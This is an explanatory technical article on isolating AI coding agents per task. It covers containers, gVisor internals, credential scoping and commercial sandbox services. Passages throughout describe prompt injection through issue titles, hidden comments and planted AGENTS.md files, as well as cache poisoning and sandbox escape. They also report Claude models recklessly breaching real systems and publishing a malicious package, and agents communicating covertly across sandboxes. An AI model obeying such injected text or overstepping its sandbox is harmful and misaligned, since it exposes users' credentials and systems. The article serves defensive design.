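# Per-Task Sandboxing and Authorization for AI Agents

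## What is an agent sandbox, and what is it for?

An agent sandbox is a restricted environment where an AI agent runs commands and code with access to only part of the machine and network. An AI agent here means a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a program or fetching a web page. Sandboxes are older than agents. Browsers use them for web pages, and security researchers use them to study malware. They are now used for agents too, because an agent that writes code usually has to run it, often before any person has read it.

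Developers increasingly create a sandbox for a single task and destroy it afterwards. A task here is a piece of work with a stated goal, a start and an end, such as fixing a failing test. The sandbox provides isolation, which stops code in one environment from reading or changing another environment or the host machine. Isolation does not settle authorization, which is the decision whether a given actor may perform a given action on a given resource. Software usually obtains authorization by presenting a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the requester's identity.

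### From model output to running code

A language model can't run anything itself; it only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains how other software acts on that output. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Software outside the model reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result. The model then either makes another request or finishes with an answer. This cycle, called the agent loop, can run for many hours without human involvement.

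Some tools are narrow, such as a lookup in one database. The shell, the program that accepts typed commands and runs them, is at the other extreme. A model with a shell tool can search files, install software, start a server or run a program it has just written. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's platform does this: the model proposes shell commands, the platform forwards them to a container (a kind of sandbox explained below), and the output goes back into the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. A coding agent's purpose is to make changes like these on the machine. OpenAI notes that the main output of its Codex agent is often the code it writes or edits there, and that the closing message only signals that it has stopped.

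*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies two properties of the loop that matter for security. First, tool results re-enter the context, so whatever a tool returns can influence what the agent does next. Second, the agent chooses its tools and arguments while it runs. An engineer therefore cannot review the agent's commands before deployment, as they could review a conventional program.

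### Why the code is untrusted

Having a person approve every command is a safeguard that "gets annoying really quickly", according to Fedora Magazine, which compares an unattended agent to untrusted code. The comparison holds even when the company behind the agent is honest and the model is good, because harmful code can get into the agent's loop in several ways.

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. Podala Narasimha's list of threats includes "benign failure", in which the cause is a mistaken model or a runaway feedback loop. A common example is an agent that gets a path wrong and deletes the wrong directory.

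Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent away from its user's instructions. It works because a model receives its instructions and its data in one stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart (Nakibly and Babo, 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*). In early 2026, the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, were running an agent that sorted incoming bug reports on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. The agent's prompt included the title of each report, which anyone could write. A suitably worded title could get the agent to install a package, and installing a package can run a script that the package's author wrote (Willison, 2026, *Clinejection*). The agent did not hold the credential for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache of stored files with the job that did, and an attacker could plant malicious files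 in that cache. Somebody did publish a compromised version, which was downloaded roughly 4,000 times before it was removed (LWN, 2026, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*).

Packages are a danger even without an injected prompt. A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers fetch from a public registry, and most software depends on many of them. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which the code repository contained no malicious code. Its setup instructions led the agent to use a package that failed on first use and displayed a command to fix the problem. The agent treated this as an ordinary setup error and ran the command, which fetched text from a record the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges.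 Fedora Magazine also mentions "slopsquatting", where attackers register malicious packages under names that language models tend to invent.

Finally, a model may do harm while pursuing exactly the task it was given. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, which it defines as being willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity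 evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Anthropic's four cases are probably not typical of coding agents, because the exercises instructed the models to attack a target and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the models' instructions said they had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place as intended.

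A sandbox has to work in all these cases, and its designer cannot know in advance which one will arise. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, and then asking which protections still hold. This seems right as a design rule, since a protection that depends on the model behaving well fails when the model misbehaves. The assumption is still far too pessimistic as a description of the average run.

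### How an ordinary container works

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, disks and network devices and divides them among the other programs. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel either carries it out or denies it.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A container is a lighter alternative, a group of ordinary processes (running programs) that use the host kernel, the one already running on the physical or rented machine. That kernel limits what the processes can see of the system around them. Docker, the maker of a widely used container system, documents the Linux features that impose these limits.

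Namespaces control what a process can see. When Docker starts a container, it creates a new set of namespaces, so processes inside the container cannot see those of the host or of other containers. The container also gets its own network interfaces. Control groups give each container a limited share of memory, processor time and disk traffic, so that one container cannot bring the machine down by using everything. They do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

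Docker also restricts what a process can do inside a container. Linux traditionally gave its administrator account, "root", power over the entire machine. Capabilities divide that power into pieces, and Docker withholds most of them by default, so a process can be root inside its container and still be unable to mount a disk or load new code into the kernel. A filter called seccomp also limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a process can make. Docker's default filter allows only listed calls, which in effect blocks around 44 of more than 300. Docker calls this "moderately protective", because a stricter filter would break more applications. The blocked calls include the io_uring family, which programs use for fast input and output, because attackers can exploit vulnerabilities there to break out of containers.

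The weakness of these restrictions is that the kernel enforcing them also handles system calls from the code they restrict. A program in a container can still make more than 250 kinds of system call to the same kernel that runs the host and all the neighbouring containers. A serious enough bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls may let the program take control of the kernel's own data, after which the namespaces and filters provide little protection.

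A recent example is Copy Fail, a flaw that became public on 29 April 2026. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) traces it to a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions, and reports that it affects many popular versions of Linux. According to UCLA (2026), the flaw dates from a 2017 code change and lets an attacker manipulate the module's interface to write chosen data into the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. The attacker can then alter a trusted system program in memory, without changing the file on disk, and become root. Containers on one machine share the kernel and its page cache, so an attacker in a compromised container can escape to the host. UCLA's notice, dated one day after the disclosure, cited reports of real attacks.

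Docker's default filter now blocks the type of connection that Copy Fail needs. But the flaw had been in the kernel for about nine years, and a filter can single out a dangerous call only after somebody knows it is dangerous.

Containers can also fail without a kernel flaw. Docker deliberately lets operators share the host's root directory with a container, for people who need it, but code in that container can then change anything on the machine. Configuration mistakes like this matter more when the code comes from a capable model. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a 2026 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that advanced models can reliably break out of containers with common configuration errors when prompted to try.

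Containers still stop accidents and unsophisticated attacks, and a well-configured container on an up-to-date kernel is a real obstacle to an attacker. When code may be hostile, though, many engineers want it to have less contact with the host kernel. gVisor reduces that contact by handling the code's system calls in a separate program. MicroVMs, which are small virtual machines built to start fast, reduce it by giving each sandbox its own kernel.

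### Two example tasks

Two tasks for the same coding agent will serve as examples from here on. In task A, a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in a software project. To do this the agent needs four things:

- the repository, meaning the project's code and its history, which the agent must read and edit;
- a package registry, since the tests will not run without the packages the project depends on;
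- a model API, the network service to which the agent's software sends the context and from which it receives the model's next request;
- a token that can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

Task A involves running a lot of code, much of it written by people the developer has never heard of. Any package the agent installs could be used to carry out the attacks described above.

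In task B, the developer asks the agent to summarise the project's public bug reports. The agent needs to read the reports and call the model, and it returns a page of text. It doesn't need to install a package, run a program or change the repository. Task B is the safer of the two tasks as far as running code goes, but strangers wrote nearly everything the agent will read.

Nakibly and Babo measured how often such strangers are hostile. They searched about 143 million GitHub issues (bug reports and similar posts), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. The visible text of one report, filed with Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026, looked like a routine complaint about special characters in a key. A hidden comment in the report instructed the project's own agent to copy its access token to a place from which a later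 step might leak it. The researchers found 43 attacks of this general kind, about one per 3.3 million items. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and removing the hidden comments stopped every attack.

So a given run of task B will almost certainly not encounter this type of attack. However, the count covers only hidden text, so it excludes attacks like the Cline one, which used a visible title. More than half of the counted attacks targeted agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review changes or run automated checks, and these agents often hold tokens or other secrets.

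The harm an injected instruction can do in task B depends largely on which credentials the agent has when it reads the instruction. If the agent still has a valid token from task A for opening pull requests, a stranger's bug report could get it to propose a change to the project over a connection that the sandbox permits. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the container or the kernel. Judging a sandbox for either task therefore means asking both what the code can reach and what it is allowed to do there.

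## Why give each task its own sandbox, not each user or session?

A sandbox isolates the work inside it from everything outside, but doesn't isolate pieces of work inside it from each other, so developers have to decide how much work to put in each one. A per-user sandbox stays available for everything that person asks. A per-session sandbox lasts for one continuous period of interaction between the user and the agent, which may include many tasks. A per-task sandbox ends when the task does.

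Per-user, per-session and per-task sandboxes all stop one user's agent from reading another user's files. Per-session and per-task sandboxes also keep anything left over from Monday's conversation out of Tuesday's. Only per-task sandboxes separate two jobs that the same person requests in one sitting, such as fixing a failing test and summarising public bug reports. If the agent fixes the test first, the summarising job may inherit the test-fixing job's token for opening pull requests. If the agent summarises the reports first, a hostile report can get it to leave something in the sandbox for the test-fixing job.

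### What a finished task leaves behind

VirtusLab's *A disposable environment for every agent CI run* lists what stays on a machine between automated jobs: files, caches, stored credentials and running processes. Environment variables can stay too.

- Files include the settings and instruction files that agents read when they start work.
- Background processes can keep running after the agent has given its answer, and can read whatever arrives later.
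- Environment variables are named values that a shell hands to the programs it starts. They often hold keys, and a line added to the shell's startup file sets them again whenever a shell opens.
- Package caches keep copies of downloaded packages so that the next installation is faster. A task that alters a cached copy may change what a later task installs.
- Credentials include any token that a login command has saved to disk.

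Task B doesn't need a shell, but if it shares an environment with task A, it probably has one. A hostile bug report could then get the agent to write a file of instructions into the project folder. When task A starts, the agent reads that file as guidance from the project's developers. By then the agent also has the token for opening pull requests, which task B never needed, and could use it to follow the attacker's instructions.

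Attackers have already tried planting instruction files. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file named AGENTS.md that the security firm Forever found on a customer's computer. Coding agents check files of that name for a project's working rules, and a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. OpenAI's Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When Forever's researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file. It ran the malware, or in most tests a harmless stand-in, in more than 90% of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project.

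Claude Code was harder to fool. In about half of attempts with a different file, it followed instructions to send its requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. That change also lasted, so the next time Claude Code started in the folder, the server could pose as the AI model and tell it to run commands with its sandbox turned off.

Forever sells protection against such attacks, and it tested files designed to succeed, so its percentages are a poor measure of how often this happens to ordinary users. But whether the changes persist doesn't depend on how often the attacks succeed. A sandbox kept for one user would preserve the altered settings just as the customer's computer would. If each task had its own sandbox, the attacker would still take over that task, but the altered settings would be deleted with the sandbox.

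The Cline attack spread from the bug-sorting agent to the publishing job through a cache they shared. Willison explains that GitHub evicts caches that grow beyond 10 GB, so an attacker can add 11 GB of junk to replace the genuine files with poisoned ones. Akamai reports cache poisoning in a 2026 wave of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infects software packages. Unlike every earlier wave, this one did not begin with a stolen credential.

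Separate sandboxes lose much of their value if they can all write to the same cache. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages between May and July 2026 by writing to a package service they could all reach. In October, the cryptographer Matthew Green commented that the agents had "the two halves of a worm" (quoted in Willison, 2026). VirtusLab, using his comment as its source, overstates this as a working worm that appeared in October. Its remedy is still sound, which is either to let a trusted job fill the cache and make it read-only for everyone else, or to give each run its own cache and destroy it afterwards.

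### Correctness is a separate reason

Engineers also want a clean environment for each task so that accidental interference doesn't make their results wrong. Suppose one task needs version 2 of a library and another project needs version 1. In a shared environment, installing one can break the other, and the agent may then spend time on a failure unrelated to its change. VirtusLab gives the example of one agent's test cleanup running while another agent is setting up its tests. When every task starts from a known state, a failing test is much better evidence about the agent's change.

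Correctness problems often have simpler solutions than a new sandbox. Python's virtual environments give each project its own set of packages. Git can check out one repository into several folders, so two agents don't overwrite each other's edits. Neither offers much protection against hostile code, because a package's install script can write outside its own folder.

Cleaning up between tasks has the same weakness. Deleting the working folder and restarting the database may be enough to make tests reliable, but VirtusLab warns that caches, credential stores, background processes and files elsewhere on the machine survive this, and any one of them is enough for an attacker.

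The security benefit of disposal is limited, however. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, treats three controls as mandatory: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking writes to configuration files. It recommends but does not require managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate. That order of priority seems reasonable, because blocking configuration changes would probably have kept the Codex attack from spreading to later tasks, even on a computer that nobody ever wiped. Destroying the sandbox is most useful for removing residue that nobody thought to block.

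### Counting what each task can reach

Tasks that share an environment also share permissions, and a small calculation shows how quickly unnecessary access builds up. Along with tasks A and B, consider task C, which draws a chart of recent sales, and task D, which works out why a server crashed. Suppose the platform copies the repository into the sandbox before task A begins, so the agent needs no permission to fetch it.

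| Task | Permissions it needs | Number needed | Number within reach if all four share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: summarise bug reports | model API, read bug reports | 2 | 7 |
| A: fix a failing test | model API, package registry, open a pull request | 3 | 7 |
| C: chart recent sales | model API, read the sales database | 2 | 7 |
| D: explain a server crash | model API, read server logs, post to team chat | 3 | 7 |
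| Total | 7 different permissions | 10 | 28 |

The four tasks need 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10 task-permission pairs, but only seven different permissions, because all four use the model API. If they share an environment that holds credentials for all seven, every task can use every permission, which makes 4 × 7 = 28 pairs. Eighteen of those are unnecessary, including five for task B. A hostile bug report could then get the agent to read the sales database and put the figures in a pull request, where anyone can see them if the project is public.

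The gap grows with the number of tasks. If each of *n* tasks needs the model API and one permission of its own, separate environments produce 2*n* pairs, while a shared one produces *n*(*n* + 1). That is 8 pairs versus 20 for four tasks, and 40 versus 420 for twenty.

These savings require separate credentials as well as separate sandboxes. Four sandboxes that each contain the same all-purpose key still make 28 pairs. This can easily happen on AgentCore, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for hosting agents, where a developer attaches an execution role (a set of permissions) when setting up an agent. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code running inside the sandbox can obtain that role's credentials. Tasks run by the same agent therefore share the role's permissions, whether they run in one sandbox or several.

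A platform could instead keep one environment and hand out credentials one task at a time. The total would then fall below 28, as long as nothing remained from earlier tasks. But a background process left over from task B could keep checking for task A's token until it arrived.

The count is an imperfect measure of risk because it treats reading a bug report and opening a pull request as equally dangerous. The comparison also works only for a fixed list of tasks, so it doesn't help the developer decide what should count as a task. If the developer merged all four jobs into one large task, the total would fall to seven pairs, even though every step could then use every permission.

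### Where commercial systems draw the line

Providers use "session" to mean different things. On AgentCore, a session normally has its own microVM. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* tells developers to create a session for each user or conversation and reuse it for related requests so that the agent keeps its context. AWS's reasons are mostly about keeping users apart. A developer who wants to isolate each task can create a new session identifier for each one, but AgentCore doesn't do this automatically.

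In Cloudflare's sandbox service, a session is a shell inside a sandbox. Cloudflare's *Session management* compares sessions to terminal tabs on one computer. Each has its own working folder and environment variables, but they all share the same files and processes, and the document says they are "not a security boundary between users". Cloudflare recommends separate sandboxes for different users and for untrusted code, but allows one user's tasks to share a sandbox.

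Cloudflare also suggests using separate sessions to keep an agent's API key away from an app the agent has written. This should prevent accidental leaks, but it is weak protection against an attack, because Linux ordinarily lets one process read the environment variables of another running under the same account.

Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* describes sandboxes as environments for specific tasks, though they can also last for a session or several days. Google keeps the agent's decision-making in a separate, trusted environment and uses sandboxes for risky operations. In a design like this, destroying a sandbox doesn't clear the conversation. If a hostile bug report from task B is still in the model's context when task A begins, the agent may follow the report's instructions even in a new sandbox. Separating tasks therefore requires starting each one with a new context as well as a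 new sandbox.

The cloud version of Codex comes closest to a sandbox for each task. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex creates a container when a user submits a task. To save time, it may start from a stored copy of an earlier container, which it keeps for up to 12 hours. Codex makes that copy after a setup script has installed the project's packages and before the agent starts work, so one agent's changes should not reach the next. But a malicious package installed during setup would reach later tasks that start from the copy, and in Business and Enterprise accounts everyone with access to the environment shares that copy. Codex does remove secrets before the agent starts.

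According to OpenAI, its Agents API gives developers who build their own agents a separate workspace for each session, rather than each task, and files remain there between requests while the sandbox exists. For developers who supply their own machines, OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* advises isolating environments "by user or workload", because agents in the same environment can reach the same files and credentials.

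The time limits vary as much as the boundaries. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* lists a default idle limit of 15 minutes for AgentCore, which developers using microVMs can set anywhere from one minute to eight hours. Each new request to a microVM restarts the idle timer, but nothing restarts its maximum-lifetime timer. When a microVM reaches its maximum lifetime, AWS destroys it, and the next request with the same identifier gets a new one. InfoQ (2026) reported that in August 2026 AWS added an option called runtime instances for agents that needed to run longer than the eight-hour limit. These run on larger rented machines in the customer's own account.

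| Service | What normally gets its own sandbox | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVMs | A session | 8 hours at most; stops after 15 idle minutes by default |
| AgentCore instances | A session, which may include several agents | 14 days at most |
| Google Cloud sandboxes | A task, a session or several days' work | 7 days for a custom container, 14 for code execution |
| Codex cloud | A task | Stored copy of the setup lasts up to 12 hours |
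| OpenAI Agents API | A session | OpenAI can delete it an hour after activity and keep-alive signals stop |

### Where does a task end?

Tasks are harder to define than users or sessions. A user has an account and a session has an identifier, but the boundary between one task and the next is often unclear. After the agent fixes the failing test, the developer may ask it to update the documentation, and then to check whether anyone has reported the same bug. A platform could reasonably treat these requests as one task or three.

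It's probably best to decide where one task ends and the next begins based on security, rather than look for a natural boundary. A new sandbox is worth creating when the next piece of work needs different permissions or brings in text or code from less trusted people. Updating the documentation uses the same repository and pull-request token, so it can stay in the current sandbox. Searching the bug reports should happen in a separate sandbox because it brings in text written by strangers.

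The user or the platform has to decide when the task has changed, because an agent that has already followed a hostile instruction can't be relied on to report the change. Giving each task its own sandbox still requires judgement, and it achieves very little if the original request was as broad as "look after this project".

Very small tasks cause a different problem. If installing the packages and running the tests were separate tasks, the platform would have to move the packages from one sandbox to the other. Each transfer can carry residue into the next sandbox, so dividing the work further eventually stops helping.

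### Work that lasts for days

Some work needs to keep its state longer than a short-lived sandbox allows. AWS's *Instances* recommends the 14-day option for long-running automation, agents that pause and resume, and several agents working on the same files. A long duration alone doesn't require tasks to share a sandbox, since a single task, such as moving a large program to a new framework, could take two weeks.

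The difficulty is deciding what should survive a pause. When one of these sessions stops, AWS terminates the machine but keeps its storage volumes and attaches them to a new machine when the session resumes. This ends background processes but preserves any planted files.

A safer method is to keep only selected results. OpenAI's Agents API saves fixed copies of the files in a designated output folder, and these remain available after the sandbox is gone. Task A's lasting result is already similar, since it is a pull request that a maintainer can read before accepting.

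This reduces what can pass between tasks, but some of what still passes may be hostile. Task B's summary might repeat an instruction from a bug report, and an agent that reads the summary at the start of task A would receive that instruction as ordinary text. Agents that store memories between tasks have the same problem.

### When a session boundary is enough

One user's tasks need protection from each other, even though the user has no reason to attack their own work, because the tasks can read material the user didn't write, such as the bug reports in task B. The attack using the malicious AGENTS.md file likewise required only one user and one computer.

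According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, agents that share a machine "must be mutually trusted", and developers should put workloads that don't meet this condition in different sessions. Developers can apply the same test to tasks by asking whether each task in a session could safely have the files and credentials of all the others.

Tasks A and B don't pass, but an afternoon of fixes to one repository usually would, if every fix uses the same token and approved packages. A series of questions about one spreadsheet would usually pass too, in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access. An attacker who injected an instruction there might spoil an answer, but would find little to steal and have no way to send it out.

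Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, with permissions limited to each task. This should work well when every task in a session can be trusted not to interfere with the others. Otherwise, a process left running by one task may be able to use the permissions that the platform grants to the next. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed under this arrangement, so the case for isolating every task is based on incidents like those above and on reasoning about what the code can access.

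A team that can't give every task its own sandbox can still isolate the most exposed tasks. In the four-task example, moving only task B to a separate sandbox with its own credentials would leave 20 pairs, two for task B and 18 for the other three tasks, which would share six permissions. That is twice the minimum, but task B would lose all five permissions it doesn't need. Task D might be next, since server logs can also contain text that an attacker wrote.

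## How does gVisor isolate a task?

gVisor puts a second kernel between a task's code and the host kernel. A program called the Sentry receives the system calls that an ordinary container would send straight to the host, and answers them itself. The Sentry does the job of Linux for the code inside, but on the host it runs as an ordinary program, with fewer permissions than most. Engineers call this kind of program an application kernel.

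Google released gVisor as open source in 2018. In October 2026, gVisor's developers announced that the project was moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation. The move places it under vendor-neutral governance, according to InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026).

### The Sentry, the Gofer and the network stack

The Sentry is a new implementation of Linux in Go, a language with built-in checks that stop a program from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory. Linux is mostly written in C, which has no such checks, and many kernel exploits depend on their absence. gVisor's developers had to rewrite memory management, filesystems, process management and much else. The Sentry never forwards a program's system call to the host, so a program in the sandbox can use only the Linux features that the Sentry implements.

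gVisor's developers deliberately left some features out of the Sentry. By the team's early count, Linux had about 350 system calls and the Sentry supported 237. The missing calls included outdated ones that no supported program used.

The Sentry can do much of its work in its own memory, but a project's files are usually on the host's disk. A separate process called the Gofer handles access to them. Each container has its own Gofer, which communicates with the Sentry over 9P, a file-access protocol. The Gofer can reach files but not the network, so an attacker who took it over could not use it to open network connections.

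The Sentry has its own network stack, the code that turns a program's data into packets and back. The host handles only finished packets, which pass through a virtual network device. Operators can switch to the host's network stack for speed, but the sandboxed program then interacts directly with the host's networking code, and a flaw in that code could let the program compromise the host.

One Sentry can serve several containers. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, gVisor isolates each pod, which is a group of containers that run together. Two tasks in separate containers of the same pod therefore share a kernel. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) warns that a flaw in gVisor could let one container break into the others in its pod, so a developer who wants to isolate two tasks should give each its own pod.

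### Intercepting system calls

The Sentry can protect the host only if the task's code cannot bypass it. gVisor supports two methods of intercepting system calls, Systrap and KVM.

Systrap has been the default since 2023. It runs the task's programs under a very strict seccomp filter (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). Docker uses the same Linux feature to block dangerous system calls, but Systrap uses it to catch calls and redirect them. When a program attempts a system call, the host kernel stops the call and sends the program a signal, which interrupts it and starts a small piece of gVisor code called a handler. The handler writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry. The Sentry handles the request and returns the result, and the program continues.

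Signals are slow, so gVisor avoids them where it can. On x86 processors, programs often make a system call with a 5-byte instruction that loads the call's number, followed by a 2-byte instruction that makes the call. When the handler finds this pair, gVisor replaces the seven bytes with a jump to code that does the handler's job. The next time the program gets there, its request goes to the Sentry without a signal. The jump's target address encodes the call's number, so it isn't lost. ARM processors had no equivalent shortcut when Bogomolov wrote.

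The KVM method is named after the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. It uses the processor's virtualization features to separate the task's code from the Sentry, but it does not emulate a computer or run a second copy of Linux. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual machines, where another layer of virtualization is slow. Most rented cloud servers are virtual machines, so Systrap is probably more useful for teams that rent servers.

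### Three requests

The simplest request to follow is getpid, which gives a program its own process number. The Sentry looks up the number in its table of the sandbox's processes and returns it without making a host call. The host's own process list has no matching entries.

A read from a pipe is less self-contained. A pipe carries data from one program to another, and in task A the test runner might use one to collect a test's output. If the test runner reads before the test has written anything, it has to wait. Both programs are in the sandbox, so the data never leaves it, but the Sentry may need the host's help with the waiting. It gets this help by calling futex, a system call that suspends part of a program until another part wakes it. The host kernel receives the futex call, with arguments from the Sentry, instead of the original read, so an attacker cannot use the read to pass it malicious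 arguments.

When a test in task A opens a settings file in the repository, the Sentry may have to go through the Gofer. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry has no permission to open files on the host, so it sends the request to the Gofer. If the sandbox is allowed to use the file, the Gofer opens it and can pass back a file descriptor, a handle to the open file, which the Sentry then uses to read the contents.

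Going through the Gofer takes time, so in June 2023 gVisor's developers turned on an option called directfs by default, which lets the Sentry access the container's files itself. Older descriptions of gVisor, in which the Sentry can't open a file, therefore overstate the protection that a default installation now provides. An operator can turn directfs off to restore the stricter arrangement.

### Why an escape usually takes two exploits

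The Sentry is a large program that handles requests from hostile code, and its developers assume that attackers could take it over. They therefore confine it with namespaces, minimal capabilities and a seccomp filter, as Docker confines an ordinary container. The filter lists the host system calls that the Sentry may make, and the host kernel kills the sandbox if the Sentry attempts any other.

In the early count, the Sentry needed 53 host calls, or 68 with networking. The list has since grown. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found that a running sandbox's filter allowed 84 calls, still about a third of the 250 or more that Docker's default filter allows. The Sentry's filter can be tighter because it only has to suit one program.

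Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. It could reach five in gVisor and 11 in a product built on ordinary containers. Reaching a feature is only the first step in an exploit. They found no seccomp filter on the container product, and Docker's default filter would probably have blocked some of the 11.

To escape, an attacker would normally have to exploit the Sentry, and then exploit the host kernel using only the calls that the Sentry may make. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other. The gVisor team illustrated this with a 2020 Linux flaw that let a program access memory beyond the end of a region. The Sentry has its own version of the affected feature, and Go's checks would probably have prevented the same mistake there. According to Google Cloud,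 customers of its gVisor-based services were protected and did not have to patch.

Copy Fail, the 2026 flaw that let code escape from ordinary containers, probably wouldn't work from inside gVisor either. Exploiting it requires a connection to the kernel's encryption module, and gVisor's *Security Model* says the Sentry cannot create new connections of this kind on the host unless the operator has turned on host networking.

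An attacker doesn't always need two exploits. Some kernel and processor flaws can be exploited just by running instructions, without making a particular system call. gVisor can't block these attacks because the task's code runs directly on the processor, so it relies on the host's defences.

### What gVisor doesn't protect against

gVisor is not designed to stop processor side-channel attacks like Spectre, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects such as timing. Defenses against these attacks come from the hardware and the host kernel, and virtual machines depend on them too.

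*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, a 2026 paper, examines a related software leak through the host's page cache, the in-memory store of files that Copy Fail exploited. gVisor doesn't always give each sandbox private copies of host files, so activity in one sandbox can leave traces that another may detect. This matters for per-task sandboxes because they often start from the same files.

gVisor also can't help if the software that launches containers is at fault. An attacker who exploited containerd, a widely used program for starting and managing containers, might get it to start a container without gVisor. The same applies to an operator's mistake. If the operator gives a sandbox access to Docker's control connection, code inside can use it to start a new container with no sandbox around it. The developers don't count this as a gVisor vulnerability, since secure installations don't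 expose the connection.

Finally, gVisor does not prevent a task from misusing resources that its sandbox was given. If task B's sandbox has a token for opening pull requests and the network access to use it, gVisor will not block the request. gVisor also relies on the host's control groups to limit processor time and memory.

### Published vulnerabilities

stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that tracks published security flaws, lists nine for gVisor since 2018. Three date from 2018, one from 2024, three from 2025 and two from 2026. Most would not have let an attacker take over the host. One could crash a sandbox, for instance, and two others exposed small details about the network or the machine.

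The two flaws from 2026 are more serious. One, published in October, let an attacker run code in the Sentry. The host's restrictions on the Sentry still held, so the attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox, as gVisor's designers intended. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Go is supposed to prevent these errors, but its checks presumably don't cover mistakes the Sentry makes when managing memory for the programs it runs.

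The other flaw, published in September, was in the Gofer and let an attacker run code on the host as root with a single exploit. The exploit worked only if the host had a certain optional feature turned on and the attacker could supply the container image, the set of files that a container starts from. In task A the platform would usually choose the image, so a malicious package could not have used this flaw by itself. A platform that accepts images from strangers would have been more exposed.

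The program that starts a gVisor sandbox also had a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) records that the program briefly ran with root-like permissions and mishandled file permissions, which gave unprivileged users access to restricted files.

The count of nine understates gVisor's security bugs because, under its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy, a bug generally gets a public identifier only if its effects cross the sandbox boundary. A flaw that lets an ordinary user inside the sandbox become root there doesn't normally get one. That is reasonable if each sandbox holds one task, but a team that runs several tasks in one sandbox would want to know about such flaws.

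### Does ordinary software still work?

Because gVisor rewrites Linux, programs may behave differently in it, and a coding agent may run almost any program. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report the largest test of gVisor's compatibility with Linux programs. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A test that fails because of the sandbox would wrongly penalise the model.

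The engineers ran 74,379 cases from ten datasets, most of them collections of real software projects, on both ordinary containers and gVisor. 86.78% passed on ordinary containers. On gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed the problems they found.

| Dataset | Cases | Passed on ordinary containers | Passed on gVisor before fixes | Passed on gVisor after fixes |
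|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

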